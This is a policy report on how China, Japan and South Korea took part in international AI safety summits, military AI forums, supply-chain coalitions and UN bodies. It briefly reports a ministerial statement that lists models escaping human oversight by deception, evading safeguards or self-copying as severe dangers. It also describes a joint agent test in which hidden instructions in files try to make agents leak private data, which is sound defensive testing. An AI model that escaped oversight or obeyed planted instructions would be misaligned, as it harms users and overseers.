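The declaration mainly concerns "frontier" AI, general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. The signatories warn that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether people misuse them or lose control of them. They are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. By joining the declaration, China accepted a much franker description of the dangers than any the three governments have written by themselves.

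The governments were more cautious about what they would do. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, recognising that their approaches might differ. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" governments at the senior meeting on the summit's second day, and China was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. But China's science ministry said the next day that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the meeting, The Japan Times (2023) reported.

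### Seoul, May 2024: leaders, ministers and companies

South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, days before the leaders of China, Japan and South Korea "noted" it at their Trilateral Summit. At the AI summit, leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a research institute in Washington.

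Japan, South Korea, eight other countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders' text from the AI Seoul Summit. China is not on the list because it had no seat at the leaders' session. The text would also have been hard for Beijing to accept, because the leaders promise to support the code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, to which China does not belong, and want AI to help "protect and promote democratic values".

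In an annex on safety science, the same governments say they intend to make their testing methods compatible, share information about models and, where appropriate, create tests together. They also want a network of institutes "among key partners". The annex shaped later work more than the declaration did.

China had a chance to join the ministers' statement of 22 May. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions, but not among the 27 countries that adopted the statement along with the European Union. The UK government's list of signatories also omits China. *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, reports that Chinese representatives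 signed a ministerial statement, but both official lists contradict this.

The statement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is the most specific on safety of the civilian texts. The ministers name two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous:

- It could give meaningful help to non-state groups, such as terrorists, that want to make or use chemical or biological weapons.
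- It could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission.

The ministers said governments should work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks become severe unless someone reduces them. Governments should also promote "credible external evaluations" of models developed in their own countries that could pose such risks. Their safety institutes, or similar bodies, would share test data and help write guidelines for testing. The ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris.

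None of these accounts explains why China stayed out. The ministers' statement does not mention democratic values or the Hiroshima process, so the most obvious objections to the leaders' text do not apply to it. China probably did not object to the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI either, because the UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution with those words by consensus that spring. Beijing may have disliked the passage on outside evaluation, or the plan for safety institutes to cooperate when it had no such institute. It may also have been unwilling to sign a statement that built on a leaders' session the hosts had left it out of.

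Companies made separate promises in Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's list of the first 16 companies includes Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Zhipu of China, but no Japanese company. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. China therefore has more companies on the list than South Korea, although the Chinese government adopted neither of the Seoul texts. Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, attended the ministers' sessions but is not on the list.

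The main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses its models' risks and when it might not release a model. By December 2025 Naver had published one, while Samsung had published one only for AI that runs on devices such as phones, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. METR listed no framework from any of the three Chinese companies. France's Mistral AI and two other companies had not published one either. The tests that Beijing requires before a chatbot's launch focus on content, so they do not replace a public plan for severe risks.

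### Paris and New Delhi: more signatures, less on safety

France hosted the third summit in February 2025. China, Japan and South Korea all signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, along with 55 other countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to the list in CNW (2025). The United States and Britain are not on the list.

China sent a more senior envoy to Paris than it had sent to Bletchley Park, and a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes at a side event. The newsletter AI Safety in China judged that the summit succeeded in emphasising development and cooperation but failed to produce concrete safety measures like those of the first two summits. The Seoul ministers had hoped to take up their proposals on thresholds, the most demanding part of the Seoul statement, in Paris, so the wider agreement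 came with weaker follow-up on those proposals.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Ninety countries, including China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, back its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026), as do the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration covers access to computing, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. In it, the governments "recognize" or "take note of" several new platforms and sets of principles, such as a shared collection of technical resources for trustworthy AI.

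The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, while "safety" and "risk" do not occur at all. In the closest passage, on "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, the governments recognise the importance of security, voluntary industry measures and suitable policies. They do not name any dangerous ability that a model might have. A government could endorse the declaration without changing anything it does. Japan and China both endorsed it three months into their dispute over Taiwan.

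Companies again made separate voluntary promises in New Delhi. The Indian government announced two core commitments by Indian companies and leading international developers (Fortune, 2026).

### The network of safety institutes

The network planned in Seoul began work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became its coordinator. The British government said the new name reflected the network's evolving priorities. The name no longer includes the word "safety", which APEC's leaders had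 left out of their AI plan a month earlier.

The network's members share their methods for testing AI, and some run tests together. They met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first guide to good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, Britain's member of the network. They still have basic questions to settle. After an earlier meeting, the institute reported that members agreed evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the software and tools around a model, but had not yet agreed on how to do it.

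Japan and South Korea both took part in the network's third joint test, which covered AI agents that use tools such as email or a web browser (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate part on cyberattacks.

The fraud and leaks part had 158 tasks, half on each subject. Most came from public sets of test questions, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Japanese, Korean and Mandarin Chinese, and had native speakers check the translations. Two AI models then attempted the tasks. The tools were simulated, so an agent that agreed to send money to a thief did no real damage.

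Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Others were harmless requests with a trap. For example, an agent might open a file for a user and find a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The agent failed if it carried out the hidden instruction or refused the user's request. In a third group, the request was unclear or carelessly made. If a user asked an agent to send information to someone whose name matched several contacts, for example, the agent should ask which one.

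Two other AI models graded each attempt, as did people who knew the language. The researchers measured how often the agents passed and how often the AI judges disagreed with the human graders. The disagreement rate matters to any country that wants to test models in its own language. If AI judges are reliable in Korean, an institute can run thousands of tests cheaply, but if they often disagree with Korean speakers, people have to read the answers.

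In this exercise, Seah and colleagues focused more on the testing methods than on the models' results. They used simulated tools, which are less realistic than real ones. The developer of the smaller agent officially supported only three of the test languages, English, French and Hindi, so poor results in Japanese or Korean would not be surprising. A regulator could not approve a chatbot on such results alone, but the work gives institutes practice in writing comparable tests. South Korea also ran its own variations. Japanese and South Korean researchers returned to testing across languages at their bilateral workshop in October 2026.

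### China beside the network

According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), China was not a founding member of the network. It was still not a member in July 2026. The joint test covered Mandarin Chinese, but no Chinese institution took part. Leaders at the Seoul summit had planned the network for "key partners", which suggests that China would need the members' agreement to join.

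The group launched in Paris, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), describes itself as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its main task as representing China in international discussions. Unlike the American and British institutes, it does not itself test the most advanced models. It is a coalition of universities, laboratories and research centres, and its exact relationship to the government is unclear. Singer and colleagues think Beijing probably supports it mainly to have a voice abroad, but they find that its leading experts seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks.

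Several of its members do test models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helped organise the industry event in Suzhou. Singer and colleagues say that the academy and other members have tested for content Beijing dislikes and for catastrophic risks, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals, although the quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge. The three-way ICT channel therefore already has a link to Chinese testing experts. If the ministers wanted a technical exchange on AI safety, they could invite the academy without first deciding whether China should join the wider network.

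CnAISDA also held a closed meeting with foreign experts in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 to discuss how to evaluate frontier AI, set standards and protect critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from South Korea, the United States and Britain, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute gives only a partial list of countries, which does not include Japan, and does not identify the South Korean participants. The meeting is therefore weak evidence of contact between the Chinese and South Korean safety institutes.

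Andrew Yao, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, told the participants that safety would come from open methods, shared standards and tests that others could repeat. The network's members have much the same aim, so the two sides are closer on how to test AI than their separate memberships suggest.

### The military summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Japan and South Korea have endorsed the main text of each of the three summits, while China has endorsed only the text of the first.

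At The Hague in February 2023, governments including China and the United States endorsed a "call to action" on the responsible use of military AI. Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, calls the text modest and says about 60 governments endorsed it. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, puts the number at more than 50.

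South Korea hosted the second military AI summit in Seoul in September 2024, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed its "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. The endorsing governments stressed international law, human oversight and risk assessment. They also agreed that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The declaration is non-binding, so it does not impose the ban described in the headline.

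Two months later, Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China's decision not to endorse the blueprint should not be read as support for giving AI that control. Beijing may have objected to another part of the blueprint, or to this forum. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) suggests that China stayed out "likely for strategic reasons", which is a vague guess. India and Israel also attended without endorsing the blueprint, and the organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

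Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed its declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others joined later, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 countries, including Japan and South Korea but not China or the United States. It was the first REAIM text that neither China nor the United States endorsed, according to RSIS.

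*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) is the most practical text on human responsibility. The governments want people and states, never machines, to answer for decisions about military AI. They agree that software that helps commanders decide should "support, not replace" human judgement. They also recommend training, testing, legal reviews of weapons, clear chains of command and records that let investigators find out what went wrong.

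They do not require a fixed minimum of human control. They say human involvement should be "appropriate", depending on matters such as the military situation, what the system does and how tired its operators are. Two armies could give a drone very different freedom to act and both claim to comply. The governments also do not mention nuclear weapons, although an international commission set up through REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on human control over their use. RSIS explains that nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals. This explains the absence of a binding agreement better than the absence of the softer 2024 wording, which the United States had accepted.

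The governments encourage one another to share information on national policies, hold joint tabletop exercises and consider crisis communication, so that an AI system's mistake does not start a fight. These recommendations would be especially useful in Northeast Asia. However, they reduce the danger only if the forces most likely to encounter each other take part. Japan and South Korea have accepted them, but China, whose ships and aircraft operate close to both, has not accepted them through REAIM.

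Several delegates cited tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubts about the future of that relationship, as reasons for the low number of endorsements in Spain, according to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. The newspaper also describes a "prisoner's dilemma" in which all governments might be safer if they all limited military AI, but each fears holding back while its rivals do not. The dilemma could apply to China as well as the United States, but neither reason comes from a Chinese official.

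The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 (79/239) and 2025 (80/58). The second called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Another 2025 resolution (80/23) dealt with the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state, including China and the United States, voted against it or abstained.

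### The record in one table

The table includes the United States because Japan and South Korea are its allies. "No" means only that a government did not endorse the text.

| Summit and text | Main subject | China | Japan | South Korea | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023: Call to Action | Military AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023: declaration | Risks of frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
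| Seoul, May 2024: leaders' declaration and annex | Safety, innovation, inclusion; network of institutes | No; not invited to the session | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024: ministers' statement | Dangerous abilities, thresholds, testing | No; attended | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024: Blueprint for Action | Military AI, including nuclear decisions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025: statement | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
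| A Coruña, February 2026: Pathways to Action | Human responsibility for military AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026: declaration | Access, skills, growth, trusted AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Japan and South Korea have always made the same choice about signing, so every split is between China and its two neighbours. Their alliances with the United States cannot fully explain this, because both also signed in Paris and A Coruña, where the United States did not. Shared views on AI, or an interest in having international rules, must explain part of their record. South Korea had a further reason to sign, because it had co-hosted a summit in one series and helped found the other.

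The table gives little support to the idea that the three countries agree on civilian AI. China endorsed a larger share of the civilian texts (three of five) than of the military ones (one of three), but there were exceptions in both groups. It endorsed a military text in The Hague, and it did not endorse a civilian text in Seoul even though it attended the meeting. It was not invited to the session that produced the other civilian text it did not endorse.

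The wording fits the record better, if "general" refers to what a text asks governments to do. The Bletchley declaration is quite specific about AI's dangers but largely leaves each country to decide how to respond. China accepted that text but stayed out of the ministers' statement six months later, in which governments took on thresholds, outside evaluations and shared test data. It returned for the broad texts of Paris and New Delhi. In the military series, China similarly endorsed a modest call to action, then stayed out when governments added more detail. On this evidence, China will sign a frank description of AI's risks but is less willing to accept common methods for dealing with them in forums that others lead.

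The host may matter as much as the wording. The texts China did not join came from Seoul, twice with Britain as a co-host, and from Spain. South Korea's relations with Beijing were poor in 2024, and both countries saw that year's summits partly as gatherings of American partners. China might have accepted the same methods in a text it had helped to draft. Eight texts are too few to separate the effect of the wording from that of the host, and Beijing's reasons are mostly unknown.

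The dispute over Taiwan does not explain the splits. Three of the four texts that China did not join came before Takaichi's November 2025 remark about Taiwan, and China and Japan both endorsed the New Delhi declaration afterward.

### Could the three have prepared together?

The three governments can sign the same declaration without coordinating. Each could decide by itself to join the 58 countries that signed in Paris or the 90 that signed in New Delhi. A common position would require more, such as a shared proposal for the text or an agreement to defend the same wording.

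Their ministers had few good opportunities to prepare one. The three-way ICT ministers' meeting had not yet resumed when the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris took place. The foreign ministers met in Busan after Bletchley Park, and the three leaders met five days after the AI Seoul Summit ended. The Suzhou meeting came ten months before the New Delhi summit, but it is not known to have covered AI. Diplomats could still have compared drafts through their embassies or at the summits themselves, and such contacts often leave no public record.

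Engineers from the three countries have shown that they can prepare for an international meeting together. Their standards bodies met in Busan to settle differences on 6G before a meeting in Geneva, with a technical question, a date and a group responsible for the answer. Ministers could prepare for a future AI summit in the same way, starting with a narrow subject such as how to check translated safety tests. China could take part without joining the network of institutes.

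## Groupings that pull the three apart, and the United Nations

Japan and South Korea belong to two groupings on AI that leave China out: Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains, and the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in the G7. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which neither Japan nor South Korea has joined. The three countries still depend on one another for memory chips, and all three take part in the United Nations' new AI bodies.

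### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore signed the founding declaration with the United States, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, which manufacturers refine into silicon for chips.

The coalition's stated aim is to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure a customer, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) explains. The founders planned to cooperate on everything from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and the most advanced AI models. They also wanted to act together against overcapacity and dumping, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea, other U.S. partners sign 'Pax Silica'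 declaration* (2025). Washington often accuses China of both, but the founders did not name China.

Pax Silica had 24 members by September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. Membership is not legally binding.

Ten of the members went further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers the protection of "sensitive technologies" and of critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks.

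Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need. They qualify if they could give "hostile actors" undue economic leverage over the signatories or a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or if their misuse or unauthorised transfer could seriously threaten the signatories' security. A Japanese machine for making memory chips could fit this definition, as could a South Korean engineer's knowledge of how to run it.

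Despite that breadth, Japan and South Korea made few specific commitments. The signatories did not attach a list of technologies, call any country hostile or promise new export bans. They stressed cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", which lets each government keep its own laws. Their firmest promise is to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

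Those groups could ask for more later. If officials compare their countries' export controls, for example, Tokyo and Seoul may have to explain why they allow a sale to China that Washington would refuse. Neither government has promised to close such gaps.

Beijing objected the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said countries should not form exclusive groupings or divide over ideology, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). A person familiar with the pact told Korea JoongAng Daily that it contains no language singling out China, and that the American host, Jacob Helberg, had consistently denied wanting to exclude any country (*Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*). That person is right about the wording, but a draft State Department letter that Reuters saw in August 2026 makes the denial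 of American intentions to exclude countries less convincing.

In the draft, the department tells 35 governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but American officials were worried about Kazakhstan, the only country then known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's new organisation. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter, or whether it would change the text first, according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. China's organisation clearly could count as a duplicative initiative, but a meeting of the Chinese, Japanese and South Korean ICT ministers hardly would, because it recruits no members and has no rules that conflict with Pax Silica.

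South Korea has begun looking for business in the coalition. It is talking to the United States about AI data centres and chip projects in other countries, and may connect its universities to a Pax Silica training programme. Seoul has said little about the talks in public because it fears a backlash from Beijing, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul eyes third-country AI, chip projects through Pax Silica*. The newspaper relies on unnamed sources in the ruling camp, and the projects are still only lists and proposals.

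### Agreements with the United States

Japan also signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States on 28 October 2025, and South Korea signed one the next day. The deals are memorandums rather than treaties. They cover AI, quantum technology and other fields, and provide for each country's AI safety institute to work with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

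Japan also has a firmer link with the United States, through a legally binding science and technology agreement that dates from 1988. The two governments have now extended it indefinitely, with a focus on critical and emerging technologies, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States and Japan Extend Science and Technology Agreement Indefinitely*. Japan has no similar agreement with China and South Korea together.

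US allies are not guaranteed access to American AI. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. Earlier US controls mainly covered chips and the machines that make them. Controls on a model can affect companies in Japan and South Korea as well as China, which gives the two US allies a reason to build their own models and keep access to other suppliers.

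### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process at the summit that May. In October the G7 leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. South Korea and China are not G7 members, so neither helped to write the Hiroshima texts.

The code lists 11 actions for developers. They should test a system for dangers before releasing it, including through simulated attacks. After release, they should watch for misuse and share information about incidents. They should also publish what the system can and cannot do, protect it from theft and, where feasible, help people recognise AI-generated content. The remaining actions include research on risks, technical standards, and safeguards for personal data and intellectual property.

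No one enforces the code, so the G7 turned to public reporting. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting scheme based on the 11 actions. Companies answer a long questionnaire, which asks, for instance, how they test their models and whether outsiders take part, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations sent in the first reports that spring, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. Customers can compare the answers, but companies are describing themselves, so a developer that tests its models badly could still make its testing sound good.

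South Korea takes part through the Friends Group, which Prime Minister Kishida launched in May 2024 for countries that support the process. The group began with 49 members, including the G7 countries and the European Union. Members back the principles but do not have to make their companies follow the code or file reports. South Korea endorsed the code again later that month in the leaders' declaration from the AI Seoul Summit. It now discusses the process with Japan in their regular AI talks.

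China is not in the group. Its regulators would find little to object to in the 11 actions, since they already require chatbots to be tested before launch and their output to be labelled. Beijing has more reason to object to the introduction, in which the G7 tells developers not to build systems that undermine democratic values. It may also object that the G7, which does not include China, wrote the code. Japan has promoted the process at both APEC digital ministers' meetings, but neither statement mentions it. In a three-way text, Tokyo would probably do better to propose one of the actions, such as sharing information about incidents, without the Hiroshima name.

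### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI in 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the organisation, known as WAICO, in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

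The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, together with ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). Five of the Asian signatories belong to ASEAN: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar.

WAICO's purpose is to coordinate members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to help developing countries use the technology. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years. He also offered cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers meet a need, since many governments have neither the chips nor the engineers to build AI themselves.

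*Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a Kommersant newspaper column by Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, sets out the agreement's terms. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Each member has one vote in its council, which tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. Japan or South Korea would therefore have less protection inside WAICO than in trilateral meetings with China, where any of the three governments can block a text.

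Sytnik also doubts that equal votes will mean equal influence. The agreement provides for no permanent body of independent scientists and sets no limit on how much one donor may give. A host country that provides most of the funding and helps prepare the decisions could therefore shape standards without outvoting anyone. This criticism carries some weight because it comes from a member country.

By late 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members but was still being set up. China was the first to ratify the agreement. On 9 November foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said Beijing would press ahead with getting the organisation running, Xinhua reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date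 for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

Neither Japan nor any other G7 country is a founder. Japan is not known to have said publicly whether it would consider joining. South Korea has not joined either. China asked several times for a senior South Korean official to attend the Shanghai conference where Xi announced the organisation, but Seoul sent a science attaché from its Beijing embassy and the head of an AI division. A South Korean official explained that the government had to consider "other aspects", according to a citizen reporter's column in OhmyNews, *'표준이 곧 권력' 미국을 겨냥한 상하이·청두의 선언*.

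A week later, South Korea sent a vice minister to the APEC meeting in Chengdu. The columnist infers that Seoul will attend an AI meeting in China if a wider forum provides diplomatic cover, but avoids one that China leads alone. The contrast fits that reading, though two meetings are limited evidence.

Members of Pax Silica need not reject WAICO automatically. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica, but in September 2026 its government told parliament that it was considering an invitation to join WAICO. If Singapore joined and kept its place in Pax Silica, Seoul would find it easier to accept at least observer status in WAICO, which Bangladesh has chosen. If Washington expelled Singapore from Pax Silica, South Korea would know that joining WAICO could lead to its own expulsion.

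### One memory chip, three countries

The three countries trade chips across these groupings. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, a fast processor is idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly. Counterpoint Research estimates that South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of the world's supply in the third quarter of 2025, and that the American company Micron made nearly all the rest.

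One supply chain for that memory begins with yttrium, a rare earth metal. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. Manufacturers coat the inside of etching machines with a hard ceramic made from yttrium. These machines cut tiny holes and trenches into silicon with plasma, an electrically charged gas that would quickly wear away most other surfaces and scatter dust over the chips.

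Japanese companies are among the leading makers of this equipment. Tokyo Electron, the largest, sells etching machines and has around 90 per cent of the market for machines that spread light-sensitive film on silicon wafers. South Korean companies use such equipment to make memory chips, which they stack and sell to companies such as Nvidia. The lack of a small quantity of Chinese yttrium can therefore delay a Japanese machine, which can in turn hold up a South Korean production line.

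Export controls cut this chain in several places, and in both directions.

| Link | What crosses the border | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China to Japan | Yttrium and other rare earths | Chinese licences since April 2025, and further restrictions during the dispute over Taiwan |
| Japan to South Korea | Machines and chemicals for making chips | None comparable now; Japan tightened controls on three chemicals from 2019 to 2023 |
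| Japan to China | Machines for making chips | Japanese licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 |
| South Korea to China | High-bandwidth memory | American restrictions since December 2024 |
| Several countries to South Korean factories in China | New machines and parts | American permission, granted for 2026 on a yearly basis |

The United States applies its export controls to some foreign products made with American technology, including South Korean memory chips. In December 2024 it used this power to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. SK Hynix and Samsung also run large memory factories in China that need American permission for new equipment. Their open-ended permission expired at the end of 2025, and Washington replaced it with a one-year approval, which makes it hard to plan factories that will run for decades.

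China has similar leverage at the other end of the supply chain, through rare earths. In October 2025 it announced that it would review case by case any export of controlled rare earths for making advanced chips. The rule covered rare earths for memory chips with 256 or more layers, which include South Korea's newest storage chips, and for the equipment to make them. China suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a truce with the United States. The two governments have since extended their tariff truce to 10 January 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, but it is unclear from the report whether the extension covers this rule.

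Japan and South Korea thus depend on US-Chinese bargaining in which they take no part. Before the Shenzhen summit, the newspaper expected Trump and Xi to discuss exchanging Chinese rare earths for American AI technology. A deal could help South Korean chipmakers or expose them to new Chinese competition, depending on what Washington gave up. Tseng reported that on the day America's partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese-owned companies from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. Japanese and South Korean data centres with Chinese customers would have to take that rule into account.

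All three countries have an economic interest in keeping the chip supply chain open. About half of South Korea's chip exports went to China and Hong Kong in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for around two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025. China needs Japanese machines to expand its own chip industry. But as that industry advances, China depends less on South Korean memory chips, so the three are competitors as well as trading partners.

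### The United Nations

All three countries belong to the two AI bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, including people from all three countries. The experts serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Their main task is to write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without recommending policies to governments.

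At the panel's companion meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss the panel's work with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The assembly planned the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI, so they avoid the subjects on which the three governments have split at military summits and in UN votes.

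In October 2026 the assembly's president made South Korea's UN ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, co-chair of preparations for the next round of the dialogue, to be held on 3 and 4 May 2027. The other co-chair is Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Co-chairs consult governments and learn early what each would accept, but they cannot impose an agenda on the membership.

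This gives Seoul an ordinary reason to speak to Beijing and Tokyo about the same AI text. At the WAICO launch, Guterres called for standards that countries would recognise in one another's systems, covering how to test models, identify risks and decide who is liable. South Korea could ask both neighbours to support a short passage on one of these topics. None of the three would have to join a bloc, and China would not be signing rules that a group of other countries had written without it.

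Shared membership alone is weak evidence that China, Japan and South Korea are cooperating on AI, since their experts may sit on the same panel and their diplomats may attend the same dialogue without exchanging any proposals.

### How much room the alliances leave

At a round table in November 2026, Kim Sung-han, a former South Korean national security adviser, said Seoul could work with China outside a narrow set of critical technologies, but realistically had to consult Washington first to avoid breaching American export controls (The Korea Times' *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity* (2026)). On this view, three-way AI policy depends partly on the United States. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, said South Korean companies could benefit in memory chips, power equipment and energy storage if the United States shuts China out of supply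 chains, though he warned that Beijing might retaliate.

The opposing argument is that countries that can stop one another's factories need to talk. A shared warning before new export controls, or a common way to show that a shipment of rare earths will not go to a weapons maker, would greatly help companies in all three. In 2024 the three leaders agreed on the need to keep communicating about export controls. But no joint arrangement for chips is known to have followed, and the governments have also used this dependence against one another. China has restricted mineral exports to Japan, and in 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of chip chemicals to South Korea, even though both are US allies.

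Dependence therefore gives the three governments good reason to cooperate, but it is a poor predictor of whether they will. It also matters more for supply chains than for AI safety, since a factory in Icheon needs Japanese machines whether or not the three governments agree on how to test chatbots.

On safety, the strongest evidence against the alliance argument is the United States' own talks with China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American and Chinese officials would use the APEC talks to work out ways to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems, VOA reported. An emergency channel that the two sides discussed in September was not yet working. But if the United States can discuss test methods with China, its allies have little reason to regard the subject as forbidden.

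The alliances limit what the three can do together on advanced chips and military AI. But nothing Japan and South Korea signed in San Francisco prevents them from working with China on labels for AI-generated images or on checking translated safety tests.
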